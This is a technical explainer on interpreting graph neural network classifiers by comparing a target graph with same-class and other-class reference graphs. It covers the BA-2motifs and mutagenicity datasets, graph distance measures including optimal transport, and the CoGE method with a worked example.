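# Explaining Graph Classifiers by Comparison with Graphs of the Same Class and of Other Classes

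## Graph classifiers and explanation by comparison

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can a social network or the parse tree of a sentence. A graph classifier assigns one class label to a whole graph. Given a molecule, for instance, it returns "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic". Many graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), which learn from labelled graphs and return a label without explaining it.

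One way to look for the reason behind a graph classifier's decision is to compare the graph it classified, the target graph, with other graphs from the dataset, the reference graphs. Some reference graphs belong to the target's class and some to a different class. Any feature that the target shares with the same-class references, and that the different-class references lack, may have led the classifier to its decision.

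### What a graph neural network computes

Every node starts with a vector of features. For an atom, this vector usually encodes the element, with a 1 in that element's position and 0 everywhere else. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) describes the three steps a GNN takes to get from these vectors to a class.

The network begins with message passing. In layer $l$, each node $v$ gathers the current vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$ and combines them with its own:

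$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

AGG is a sum, a mean or a maximum, and UPDATE is typically a small neural network with trained weights. After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $L$ edges of that node. The vector from the last layer is the node embedding.

Pooling then merges all the node embeddings into one graph embedding, again by a sum, a mean or a maximum:

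$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\}\big)$$

Last, a classifier head $\phi$ turns the graph embedding into one raw score per class, and the softmax function rescales these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_G)\big)$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest value. By this point, a single vector represents all the nodes, and it doesn't show which nodes led to the prediction. Explanation methods try to recover that information.

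### Houses and cycles

Much of the work on explaining graph classifiers relies on BA-2motifs, an artificial dataset that Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built for *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Each graph has a random base of 20 nodes, grown by the Barabási–Albert procedure, in which nodes arrive one at a time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Attached to the base is a five-node motif (a small recurring subgraph). The label depends only on this motif, which is a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) in half of the graphs and a cycle in the other half.

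The dataset as people use it has 1,000 graphs, 500 per class, according to Lu and colleagues. Luo and colleagues give 800 in their text but 1,000 in their table, and *MotifExplainer* (2022), a later explanation method, repeats the 800. The smaller number may come from a training split like the one in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023), where Xiong, Schnake and colleagues train on 800 of the 1,000 graphs. The numbering of the classes also varies, so "house graphs" and "cycle graphs" are safer names than "class 0" and "class 1".

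A house graph is a five-node cycle with one extra edge. Removing the edge between the square and the roof leaves the cycle, and joining any two nodes of the cycle that are not already neighbours makes a house. Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, where adding a single edge changes a cycle graph into a house graph.

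Lu and colleagues, who count every edge twice, report a lower quartile of 50 edges and an upper quartile of 52, which means that a typical cycle graph has 25 edges and a typical house graph has 26. Removing the motif and the one edge that connects it to the base leaves 19 edges for the 20 base nodes. A connected graph with 20 nodes and 19 edges is a tree, so the only loops in the graph are in the motif. A classifier could therefore do well on BA-2motifs by responding to one extra edge anywhere in the graph, without detecting a house. The dataset's makers nonetheless declare the whole house to be the reason for the label, and researchers score explanations against it.

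The nodes carry no information of their own. Villia and colleagues give every node the same ten-dimensional vector, and Xiong and colleagues give every node the single value 1. The choice of AGG therefore matters. The mean of identical vectors is that same vector, so a network that only averages would give every node in every graph the same embedding. A sum avoids this because a node with three neighbours receives a larger total than a node with two. The three-layer network of Xiong and colleagues uses sums and classifies every test graph correctly.

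If we ignore the link to the base, the only house nodes that differ from cycle nodes after one layer of such a network are the two at the ends of the extra edge, the crossbar. They have three neighbours, while cycle nodes have two. Each of the other three house nodes is adjacent to at least one end of the crossbar, so after two layers this single edge has given all five nodes embeddings that no node of a plain cycle has. How much of the house a method marks can therefore depend on whether it compares drawings or embeddings.

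### Marking a part and showing an example

Most explanations of graph classifiers mark a part of the target. Luo and colleagues write the target as a sum, $G_o = G_s + \Delta G$, where $G_s$ is the explanation subgraph and $\Delta G$ is the rest, which the prediction does not need. They look for the $G_s$ that best preserves the original prediction when the classifier receives it alone. A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ possible choices of $G_s$, more than 33 million for a cycle graph of 25 edges, so their method trains a second network to give each edge a weight instead of trying every choice. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias's *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires the subgraph to receive the same class as the full graph.

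An explanation of this kind only marks a part of the target. If it marks the house, for example, a viewer who does not already know the dataset cannot tell whether other graphs of the class also have houses, or whether graphs of the other class lack them.

The alternative is to show whole examples. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey this approach in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, where "natural" means that the examples come from the training data. Such examples are plausible by definition because they are not generated, and they put the decision in the context of other cases. However, people may not see why two examples count as similar. In the survey's illustration, two objects are both red and round, and the viewer thinks the colour makes them similar, while the model uses the shape. The problem is worse for graphs, because viewers can miss a house that appears in two 25-node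 drawings with different layouts.

Comparison with reference graphs can combine the two approaches. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) takes its references from the training graphs, as an example-based method would, but compares them with the target node by node, using the classifier's node embeddings. This comparison shows which of the target's nodes have close counterparts in a reference, so the method can return a marked part of the target together with the graphs that justify the marking.

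### Why both classes are needed

When we compare a target house graph with another house graph, all six edges of the house have counterparts. Much of the base does too, because the same random procedure generated both trees and they are full of the same small forks and dead ends. Sharing alone is therefore a poor filter, since it keeps much of the base along with the house.

Comparing the target with a cycle graph removes the common forks and dead ends of the base, which the cycle graph also has. An edge-by-edge comparison also removes five of the house's six edges, leaving only the crossbar. The crossbar is exactly what separates the classes, but few people would recognise a house from it alone. With a comparison of embeddings, all five nodes of the house can stand out, for the reason given above.

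Comparing the target with graphs of another class also has a weakness, because it picks up accidental differences. The target's base might include a hub with nine neighbours while the cycle graph's base has none. The hub then distinguishes the target from the cycle graph but has nothing to do with the class. Comparing the target with other house graphs reveals this, because most of them have no such hub. A part that remains after both comparisons is common among house graphs and absent among cycle graphs, and both comparisons are needed to establish that.

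"Same class" can mean that two graphs have the same label in the dataset or that the classifier predicts the same class for both. An explanation of a decision has to use the predicted class. Poché and colleagues point out that a similar example confuses people when the model has classified it differently from the target. The two meanings coincide when the classifier is perfectly accurate, so the difference does not show on BA-2motifs. But the classifier that Xiong and colleagues trained on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules described below, gets about one test graph in six wrong, so a reference graph with the target's label may well have a different predicted class.

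### Origins in case-based reasoning

The procedure derives from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by going back to similar old ones. Poché and colleagues describe a cycle of four operations: the system retrieves the most similar stored cases, reuses what they contain, revises the solution where the new problem differs, and retains the result for later. Such systems attracted interest in medicine and other fields where people need to justify their conclusions, because the retrieved cases serve as the justification.

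An analyst can pair a neural network, which does not work this way, with a case-based system used only to explain it. The survey calls such a pair twin systems. In practice the case-based twin does little more than retrieve examples, often the $k$ training examples nearest to the new one. This retrieval is the basis for the same-class references.

The different-class references go back to the "nearest unlike neighbour", the stored case from another class that is closest to the new case. Poché and colleagues report an argument by Keane and co-workers that this was the ancestor of today's counterfactual explanations, which present a close variant of the input that the model classifies differently. For a house graph, a good nearest unlike neighbour would be a cycle graph with a very similar base. A dataset of 1,000 random graphs might not contain one. An explainer that edits graphs can delete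 the house's crossbar instead, but it then shows a graph that nobody has observed.

### Molecules, and the datasets called MUTAG

The standard test on real data concerns mutagenicity, the tendency of a compound to cause genetic mutations. Chemists measure it with the Ames assay, in which they expose the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* to the compound and record whether mutations follow (*Generating Graphs for a Reason*, 2026). The classifier receives the molecule as a graph and must predict the assay's outcome.

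References from a different class are useful for explaining how molecules are classified. Luo and colleagues show a mutagenic molecule in which GNNExplainer, an earlier method that treats each graph in isolation, marked the carbon rings and part of a nitro group (NO₂). Carbon rings are frequent in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they don't distinguish the classes. Comparing the molecule with a few non-mutagenic ones would have cast doubt on the explanation. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the rings as the shared base and the nitro and amino (NH₂) groups as the motifs, by analogy with BA-2motifs graphs.

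Xiong and colleagues describe the known cause of mutagenicity in one of their examples as an amino group combined with an aromatic carbon ring. If the combination matters, the ring is part of the reason even though harmless molecules also have rings, and a comparison that removes everything the classes share will remove half of the cause. GNNExplainer may also have correctly marked the rings as something the classifier used, even though rings do not distinguish the classes.

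The name MUTAG has been used for at least three datasets, so anyone who compares results on these molecules has to check which one a paper used. Xiong and colleagues distinguish the two main ones. Their MUTAG has 188 graphs and goes back to a 1991 article by Debnath and co-workers, while their Mutagenicity has 4,337 graphs and goes back to a 2005 article by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. *NICE* (2026), a recent explanation method, uses the larger set under its proper name, but Luo and colleagues call it MUTAG, and so does *MotifExplainer*. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the larger set's name and size correctly but credits it to Debnath.

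The June 2026 paper by Villia and colleagues uses a third version, which it calls "Mutag". It has 2,301 graphs, split into sets of 1,840, 230 and 231. This version is a selection known as Mutag0, in which every mutagenic molecule contains a benzene ring with a nitro group and no non-mutagenic molecule does. Its graphs average about 30 nodes, which suggests that they were selected from the 4,337 molecules.

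Even papers that name the dataset correctly may use different graphs. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) keeps 3,961 Mutagenicity graphs after preprocessing. Xiong and colleagues report an average of 16.9 nodes per Mutagenicity graph, compared with 30.32 in *NICE*, perhaps because Xiong and colleagues leave out the hydrogen atoms. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* uses a separate Ames benchmark of 6,506 compounds, published by Hansen and co-workers in 2009.

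| Graphs | Contents | Name in use |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | Nitro compounds from Debnath and co-workers (1991) | MUTAG: Xiong and colleagues |
| 4,337 | Molecules from Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005) | Mutagenicity: Xiong and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, *NICE*, *TN-SHAP-G*; MUTAG: Luo and colleagues, *MotifExplainer* |
| 3,961 | Mutagenicity after preprocessing | Mutagenicity: *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* |
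| 2,301 | Mutag0 selection | Mutag or MUTAG: Villia and colleagues, June 2026 |
| 6,506 | Ames benchmark from Hansen and co-workers (2009) | Ames: *Generating Graphs for a Reason* |

Whether a substructure can explain a classification depends on the dataset. The title of Debnath's article limits its subject to aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. If all 188 molecules carry a nitro group, a method that marks nitro groups has found a feature common to both classes, which cannot distinguish mutagenic molecules from harmless ones. In Mutag0, by contrast, the molecules were selected so that a nitro-bearing ring perfectly predicts the label. The classifier of Villia and colleagues reaches 98.7% accuracy on Mutag0, while that of Xiong and colleagues reaches 83.16% on the full Mutagenicity set. The models differ, but the large gap is probably due more to the selection, which removed molecules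 that are mutagenic for other reasons.

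## Measuring how alike two graphs are and choosing the references

Comparing a target graph with similar graphs requires a definition of similarity. Some distances depend only on the graphs' nodes, node features and edges, while others depend on the vectors that the classifier computes. Two reasonable distances can rank the same dataset in very different orders, so the choice of distance affects which parts of the target the comparison marks.

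### Counting edits

Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one graph $G$ into another graph $H$:

$$d_{\mathrm{GED}}(G,H)=\min_{s\in S(G,H)}\ \sum_{e\in s}c(e)$$

$S(G,H)$ is the set of all edit sequences that turn $G$ into $H$, and $c(e)$ is the cost of one edit, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, or changing a node's label. If every edit costs 1, the distance between a house and a five-node cycle is 1.

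Graph edit distance is simple to define but slow to calculate. The problem is NP-complete, as Ontañón explains in *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020), so the time needed by every known exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the graphs. *WILTing Trees* (Negishi, Gärtner and Welke, 2025) limited the calculation to 30 seconds per pair of graphs and used the best sequence of edits found by then. A faster approximation takes time proportional to $n^3$ for graphs of $n$ nodes, but it matches nodes only by their labels and the edges that touch them, so it misses larger structures.

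Someone also has to set the cost of each edit. If all edits cost the same, swapping a chlorine atom for a bromine atom counts as much as swapping it for a hydrogen atom, although the second swap may change the molecule's effect on a cell far more. Ontañón describes methods that instead learn the costs from labelled graphs.

On BA-2motifs, edit distance would mostly measure differences between the random trees that form the base of each graph. A house graph and a cycle graph with the same tree are one edit apart, while two house graphs with different trees are usually many edits apart. The nearest graphs to a house graph are therefore those with similar trees, whatever their motif. This helps to find a reference from a different class, but not to find graphs that share the motif.

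### Comparing coloured neighbourhoods

Graph kernels score the similarity of two graphs, often by counting the small patterns they share. Several use the Weisfeiler-Leman procedure, in which each node starts with a colour that represents its features. In every round, each node gets a new colour that encodes its previous colour and those of its neighbours. This is message passing without trained weights, and each round takes time proportional to the number of edges.

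The Weisfeiler-Leman optimal assignment distance pairs the nodes of two graphs so that as many colours as possible match, then counts the mismatches. For example, a house and a five-node cycle differ by one edge. After two rounds of recolouring, each node has three colours, including its starting colour, so the five pairs of nodes give 15 comparisons. All five starting colours match. Three match after the first round, because three house nodes have two neighbours, like every cycle node. None match after the second, so the distance is 7 out of 15.

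Colours either match or don't, so two neighbourhoods that differ by one atom count as no more alike than two that have nothing in common. Every colour also has the same weight, whether or not it matters to the classification. Some different graphs also get identical colours. Without node features, for example, a six-node cycle and a pair of separate triangles are indistinguishable, because every node in both has two neighbours.

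### What pooling hides

The simplest distance that uses the classifier is the length of the difference between two graph embeddings, $\lVert h_G-h_H\rVert$. It takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier computes these vectors anyway. But pooling has already merged the nodes, so node-level differences can cancel out.

Two graphs with different structures can have the same pooled embedding. For example, butane's four carbon atoms form a chain, while isobutane has one carbon in the centre bonded to the other three. If every atom starts with the value 1 and a single layer adds up the neighbours' values, each node's embedding is its number of neighbours. The embeddings are then 1, 2, 2 and 1 for butane and 3, 1, 1 and 1 for isobutane. Both sets add up to 6 and average 1.5, so the distance between the pooled embeddings is zero. Real embeddings have dozens of dimensions, which makes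 an exact tie unlikely, but differences between nodes can still partly cancel out.

Averaging node embeddings also hides a graph's size. If all nodes have the same features, cycles of any length have the same average embedding. Adding up the embeddings keeps the size, but then two molecules may be far apart mainly because one is bigger. Neither distance shows which nodes differ. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* therefore compares the whole sets of node embeddings. Its explanations became less accurate when the distance between averages replaced this comparison.

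### Optimal transport between node embeddings

To compare two sets of node embeddings, give each of the $n$ nodes in $G$ the weight $1/n$, and each of the $m$ nodes in $H$ room for $1/m$. A transport plan $P$ lists how much weight $P_{ij}$ moves from node $i$ to node $j$. Moving one unit costs the distance between the two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, and the optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

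$$d(G,H)=\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\quad\text{where}\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=\tfrac1n,\ \ \sum_iP_{ij}=\tfrac1m$$

The problem goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move earth with the least effort. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, credit the version above to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942. It allows the weight at one point to split between several destinations, which makes it possible to compare graphs with different numbers of nodes.

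Propane, with three carbon atoms in a chain, has the embeddings 1, 2 and 1. Each of its atoms carries a weight of 1/3, and each of isobutane's four atoms has room for 1/4. The three outer atoms of isobutane, all with embedding 1, have room for 3/4 between them. The cheapest plan is:

| From propane | To isobutane | Weight | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two end atoms (1) | Outer atoms (1) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
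| Middle atom (2) | Central atom (3) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Middle atom (2) | Outer atoms (1) | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 |

The total is 1/3, the smallest possible, because the middle atom's weight of 1/3 must move a distance of at least 1 to reach any atom of isobutane. A worse plan, which sends all of the middle atom's weight to the outer atoms and fills the central atom from the ends, has a total of 5/6. The same calculation gives 1/2 for butane and isobutane, whereas comparing their pooled embeddings gave zero.

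The last column also shows each contribution to the distance. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, split a transport distance into such contributions, and then split each contribution among the dimensions of the vectors. They warn against reading the transport plan alone. The table shows why, since the end atoms carry two thirds of the weight but the whole distance comes from the middle atom.

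For two graphs with $n$ nodes each, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best plan in time proportional to $n^3$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds a slightly blurred plan by repeated rescaling, in time proportional to $n^2$ per round. Both are fast for molecules of 30 atoms. The distance depends on the edges only through the embeddings, so it leaves out any structure that the network failed to encode. It also doesn't directly reflect the graphs' sizes, because each graph's weights add up to 1.

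### Comparing structure by transport

Gromov–Wasserstein distance applies transport to the graphs themselves, with no embeddings. Let $D_G(i,k)$ be the length of the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $k$ of $G$. A good plan sends pairs of nodes to pairs that are equally far apart:

$$\mathrm{GW}(G,H)=\min_P\Big(\sum_{i,k\in G}\ \sum_{j,l\in H}\lvert D_G(i,k)-D_H(j,l)\rvert^2\,P_{ij}P_{kl}\Big)^{1/2}$$

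If we match a house to a five-node cycle corner by corner, the only distance that differs is the one between the ends of the crossbar, which is one step in the house and two in the cycle. The pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order, with a weight of 1/25 each time, so this matching gives a value of $\sqrt{2/25}\approx0.28$.

The distance is zero only when the two graphs have the same structure, which no distance based on colours or embeddings can guarantee. But finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Approximations take time proportional to $n^3\log n$ and can return a plan that is only locally optimal. The distance also ignores node features. The fused version includes them by replacing the squared term with $\alpha\lvert D_G(i,k)-D_H(j,l)\rvert^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$ and taking the square root of each term instead of the whole sum. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight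 to structure.

Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026), in *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*, used both distances to classify graphs. Their classifier gives each graph the majority label among its $k$ nearest training graphs, so its accuracy indicates how often structural neighbours belong to the same class. Using structure alone, it reached 85.21% accuracy on BZR (405 molecules labelled by whether they bind to a receptor), 77.95% on COX-2 (a similar set of 467 molecules), and 70.44% on PROTEINS, where the task is to recognise enzymes.

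These figures look better than they are because the classes are unequal. In COX-2, 365 of the 467 molecules are inactive, so answering "inactive" every time would score 78.16%, slightly more than the structural neighbours did. Always choosing the larger class would score about 79% on BZR and 60% on PROTEINS. The paper also reports that its method beats a graph neural network, but on COX-2 and PROTEINS that network's accuracy equals the share of the larger class, so it probably learned nothing.

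Adding node features raised the accuracy to 86.95%, 80.31% and 74.75%. On COX-2 and PROTEINS the best setting was $\alpha=0$, which leaves out the path lengths. Structure alone can be enough when it differs strongly between classes. For example, the method perfectly separated random graphs with two pronounced communities from random graphs with none. When the communities were faint, its accuracy was only 62%, although a kernel that compares shortest-path lengths reached 96.5%. The structure therefore still distinguished the classes, but Gromov–Wasserstein distance captured little of the difference.

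### What distances between embeddings reflect

A structural neighbour, then, may well belong to another class. Negishi and colleagues asked whether a classifier's own embeddings behave differently. They trained 48 networks on each dataset, varying the architecture, the number of layers, the width and the pooling. For each graph $G$ they found the $k$ nearest graphs by pooled embedding, and calculated the share $A_k(G)$ of these with a different label from $G$ and the same share $B_k(G)$ among all the remaining graphs. Their measure of alignment is the average difference:

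$$\mathrm{ALI}_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal D}\big(B_k(G)-A_k(G)\big)$$

If one in ten neighbours has a different label, against half of the other graphs, the difference is 0.4.

Training consistently raised the alignment, and the values for trained and untrained networks overlapped little. More accurate networks also tended to have higher alignment. The rank correlation between alignment and test accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.70 on Mutagenicity, and between 0.46 and 0.50 on ENZYMES, a set of proteins in six classes. The exception was IMDB-BINARY, a set of film-cast networks, where the correlation on test graphs ranged from −0.43 to 0.16, depending on $k$.

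Structural distances did not show this pattern. Negishi and colleagues compared the embedding distances with four structural distances, including graph edit distance and the optimal assignment distance. Training did not consistently bring the embedding distances closer to any of the four, and the correlation with accuracy was positive on some datasets and negative on others.

Training a classifier to separate classes puts the embeddings of same-class graphs close together, which can be a problem for explanation. The graphs nearest to the target may be near because the classifier gives them the same answer, even if they look nothing like the target to a person. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024), which groups similar motifs, needs distances between embeddings to follow structural similarity. It assumes that they do and adds a term to the training loss to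 encourage this.

### Tracing the distance to subgraphs

*WILTing Trees* also offers a way to find which substructures make two embeddings far apart. It arranges all the Weisfeiler-Leman colours in a dataset as a tree. Each colour is a child of the colour that the same graph node had in the previous round, so colours further from the root describe larger neighbourhoods. Every link has a weight $w$, and the distance between two colours is the sum of the weights on the path between them.

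Optimal transport on a tree has a shortcut. Let $\nu_c^G$ be the number of times colour $c$ occurs in $G$. For graphs of equal size, the cheapest plan costs

$$d_{\mathrm{WILT}}(G,H)=\sum_c w_c\,\lvert\nu_c^G-\nu_c^H\rvert$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of the link above $c$. Once the colours are known, this takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For graphs of different sizes, one can divide the counts by the number of nodes or pad the smaller graph with dummy nodes. With every weight at 1/2, the padded version is the optimal assignment distance, and a house and a cycle are again at distance 7.

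Negishi and colleagues then adjusted the weights to make the tree distances match the distances between a trained network's graph embeddings. For a three-layer network with sum pooling trained on Mutagenicity, the typical error was 0.008 on a scale where the largest distance is 1, compared with 0.060 for equal weights. Most weights ended up close to zero. Even when a penalty forced about 95% of the weights to exactly zero, the fit remained much better than with equal weights, so a small set of neighbourhoods accounts for most of the distances.

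On Mutagenicity, some of these neighbourhoods match substructures that chemists already knew, from a list by Kazius and co-workers of seven that make molecules mutagenic. Among the ten colours with the largest weights, excluding those in fewer than 1% of the molecules, four matched an item on the list for the network that sums and three for a network that averages. The matches include epoxides (three-membered rings with an oxygen atom) and aliphatic halides. Nitro groups on aromatic rings matched only in part, because a colour always covers everything within a fixed number of steps from one atom, whether or not it belongs to the functional group.

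A large weight means that a substructure moves the graph embedding, but it does not give the direction. Two molecules can be far apart and still be on the same side of the classifier's boundary. The weights also describe a whole dataset, so explaining the decision for one graph still requires references for that graph.

### How many references, and how near

A single reference may differ from the target in a way that isn't typical of the reference's class. Suppose that one cycle graph in five has a hub like the target's. A randomly chosen cycle graph will lack the hub 80% of the time, but the chance that ten such graphs all lack it is about 11%. More references therefore give a better test of whether a difference is typical, but each additional one is farther from the target and adds more irrelevant differences. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* uses the ten nearest graphs of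 each class, measuring distance by optimal transport with equal node weights. In the experiments of Hohmeier and colleagues, the best number for classification ranged from 1 on BZR to 10 on PROTEINS, which suggests that no single value suits every dataset.

The analyst can also choose typical graphs instead of near ones, such as the medoid, which has the smallest average distance to the rest of its class. A typical reference shows what the class usually looks like, and the same one can be used for every target. But its base may be quite unlike the target's, and then much of what the comparison marks will belong to the base. The graph of the other class with the nearest embedding, by contrast, often lies close to the classifier's boundary, where graphs tend to be unusual for their class. An analyst who wants to know why this target got its label should probably start with near references,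 then use typical ones to check whether the difference holds more widely.

A larger pool offers closer matches but takes longer to search. At 30 seconds per pair, comparing one Mutagenicity molecule with the other 4,336 by edit distance would take 36 hours. Comparing pooled embeddings can narrow the search to a few hundred candidates almost instantly, and optimal transport can then rank those. However, the first step may miss a good match because pooling loses detail.

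### True or predicted labels

The choice between the dataset's labels and the classifier's predictions matters most when the classifier misclassifies the target. Suppose that acid groups are common among harmless molecules and nitro groups among mutagenic ones. The classifier has learned to associate nitro groups with mutagenicity, so it classifies a harmless molecule with both groups as mutagenic.

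| Labels | Same-class references | Different-class references | Part that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Harmless molecules, many with an acid group | Mutagenic molecules, many with a nitro group | Acid group |
| Predicted | Molecules classified as mutagenic, many with a nitro group | Molecules classified as harmless, few with a nitro group | Nitro group |

The acid group may explain chemically why the molecule is harmless, but it cannot explain why the classifier called it mutagenic. The nitro group caused that mistake, and only an explanation that uses the predicted labels finds it.

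Both questions are legitimate. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for explaining predicted links in knowledge graphs, calls explanations "phenomenon-focused" if they support the true label and "model-focused" if they account for the model's behaviour. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph neural networks, requires users to choose between the two. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark of power grids, compares methods on phenomenon-focused explanations, which suits engineers who want to know why a grid fails. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues that an explanation must reflect the model's behaviour even where the model has learned patterns that diverge from human labels, and this is the right standard for anyone checking a classifier.

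*Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* defines its classes by the dataset's labels but measures distance with the classifier's embeddings. When the target is misclassified, the graphs nearest to it by embedding are mostly ones that the classifier treats like the target but whose true label differs from the target's. This problem could not show up in the method's main test, because the classifier there was 99% accurate.

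### Near-duplicates

Datasets often contain the same graph several times. Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, searched 54 datasets for graphs with identical structure. In MUTAG, which has 188 graphs, 42% of the graphs are identical to at least one other if we ignore atom types, and 19% are if we include them. About 7% have the same structure as a graph of the other class. The distance between two such graphs is zero by any purely structural measure, so a structural comparison finds no difference to mark. If we include atom types, no identical graphs belong to different classes.

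A same-class twin is the nearest possible reference but one of the least useful, because every part of the target has a counterpart in it. If the twin was in the training set, however, it is a sign that the classifier may have memorised the answer. Close variants cause a similar problem because they fill the list of references. Chemists often test many versions of one molecule, and *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) counted, for a single protein, 323 pairs of similar active molecules with one member in the training set and the other in the validation set. If all ten references are versions of the same molecule, they also share its accidental features, and comparing the target with all ten reveals little more than comparing it with one.

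Removing exact duplicates is easy, and Ivanov and colleagues published cleaned versions of the datasets. For close variants, the analyst can go down the ranked list and skip any graph within a set distance of one already chosen. The references will then be somewhat farther from the target, but a part the target shares with most of them is less likely to be shared only because they come from one family of molecules.

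## Comparing with both classes at once by optimal transport

Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich proposed CoGE in their 2020 workshop paper *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*. The method gives every node of the target a weight, compares the target with ten references from each class, and adjusts the weights until the target looks more like the other class and less like its own. The explanation consists of the nodes that lose weight.

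### Why deleting an edge can mislead

Occlusion tests whether an edge matters by deleting it and running the classifier again. The technique comes from image recognition, where an analyst blacks out a pixel and checks how the output changes. Unlike blacking out one pixel, deleting one edge may produce an input that resembles nothing in the classifier's training data.

Faber and colleagues show this with a classifier that detects cliques, which are groups of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. Occlusion gave its highest score to an edge outside any clique. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the classifier had been trained only on connected graphs, so its output probably changed because the split graph was unlike the training graphs. The bases of BA-2motifs graphs are trees, so deleting any base edge would also split the graph and could give that edge a misleadingly high score.

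The three researchers compare the problem to adversarial attacks, in which someone looks for a small change to a graph that fools the classifier. An explanation method that looks for the edits with the largest effect may find the same weaknesses. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only data that fit the training distribution, a requirement they call "distribution compliant explanation". CoGE meets it by taking its reference graphs from the training set and running the classifier only on unedited graphs.

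The requirement does not rule out every edit, because some edited graphs also fit the distribution. Deleting the crossbar of a house in BA-2motifs gives an ordinary graph of the cycle class, and the classifier's answer for that graph is as trustworthy as any other. Because CoGE uses only existing graphs, it excludes informative edits as well as misleading ones.

### The loss

CoGE starts from the node embeddings of the target and the references. In the transport distance described earlier, each of the target's $n$ nodes had the weight $1/n$. Here the target's weights $w$ can vary, as long as they add up to 1, while the nodes of a reference keep equal weights. If $d_w(G,H)$ is the transport distance from the reweighted target $G$ to a graph $H$, CoGE looks for

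$$w^{*}=\arg\min_w\ \big[L_{\text{diff}}(w)-L_{\text{same}}(w)+L_{\text{self}}(w)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\frac1{10}\sum_{H\in D}d_w(G,H),\qquad L_{\text{same}}=\frac1{10}\sum_{H\in S}d_w(G,H),\qquad L_{\text{self}}=d_w(G,G)$$

$D$ contains the ten nearest graphs with a different label, and $S$ contains the ten nearest with the same label. CoGE chooses both sets while the target's weights are still equal and keeps them fixed throughout. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Every step requires 21 transport distances, ten for each set and one from the target to itself.

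A low weight marks an important node because of how CoGE optimizes the two losses. CoGE minimizes $L_{\text{diff}}$. If a node has no close counterpart in the different-class references, its weight has to travel far, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to take weight off that node. $L_{\text{same}}$ has a minus sign, so CoGE makes it large. If a node has close counterparts in the same-class references, its weight barely has to travel, so taking weight off it makes more of the total weight travel far. Both losses therefore take weight off a node if other graphs of its class have something like it and graphs of the other class do not. The nodes that keep their weight are the ones the target shares with the other class.

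$L_{\text{self}}$ is the distance between the reweighted target and the same target with equal weights, so it penalizes any change to the weights. Without it, when there is one reference, minimizing $L_{\text{diff}}$ makes each reference node take its whole share of weight from the nearest target node, and a target node that is never the nearest gets no weight. Suppose the target has two background nodes with embeddings 0 and 0.1, and the reference has a background node at 0. The node at 0.1 loses all its weight, although it has a close counterpart, and CoGE would mark it as part of the explanation. With $L_{\text{self}}$ in the loss, moving weight between the two nodes raises $L_{\text{self}}$ by at least as much as it lowers $L_{\text{diff}}$.

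### A worked example

Suppose each node embedding is a single number. Half of the target's nodes are background nodes at 0, and half are motif nodes at 1. Let $m$ be the total weight of the target's motif nodes, so $m=0.5$ when all nodes have equal weight. The same-class reference also has half its nodes at 0 and half at 1. The different-class reference has half its nodes at 0 and its motif nodes, the other half, at −1.

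None of the target's nodes lies to the left of any node of the different-class reference, so all weight moves left and the cost is the difference between the two averages. The target's average is $m$ and the reference's is −0.5, so $L_{\text{diff}}=0.5+m$. The target differs from the same-class reference only in how much weight sits at 1, and any surplus or shortage has to move one unit, so $L_{\text{same}}=|m-0.5|$. The equally weighted target has the same make-up as that reference, so $L_{\text{self}}$ is also $|m-0.5|$. $L_{\text{same}}$ and $L_{\text{self}}$ cancel, which leaves a total loss of $0.5+m$. This is smallest at $m=0$, where the motif nodes have no weight left, and CoGE marks exactly the motif.

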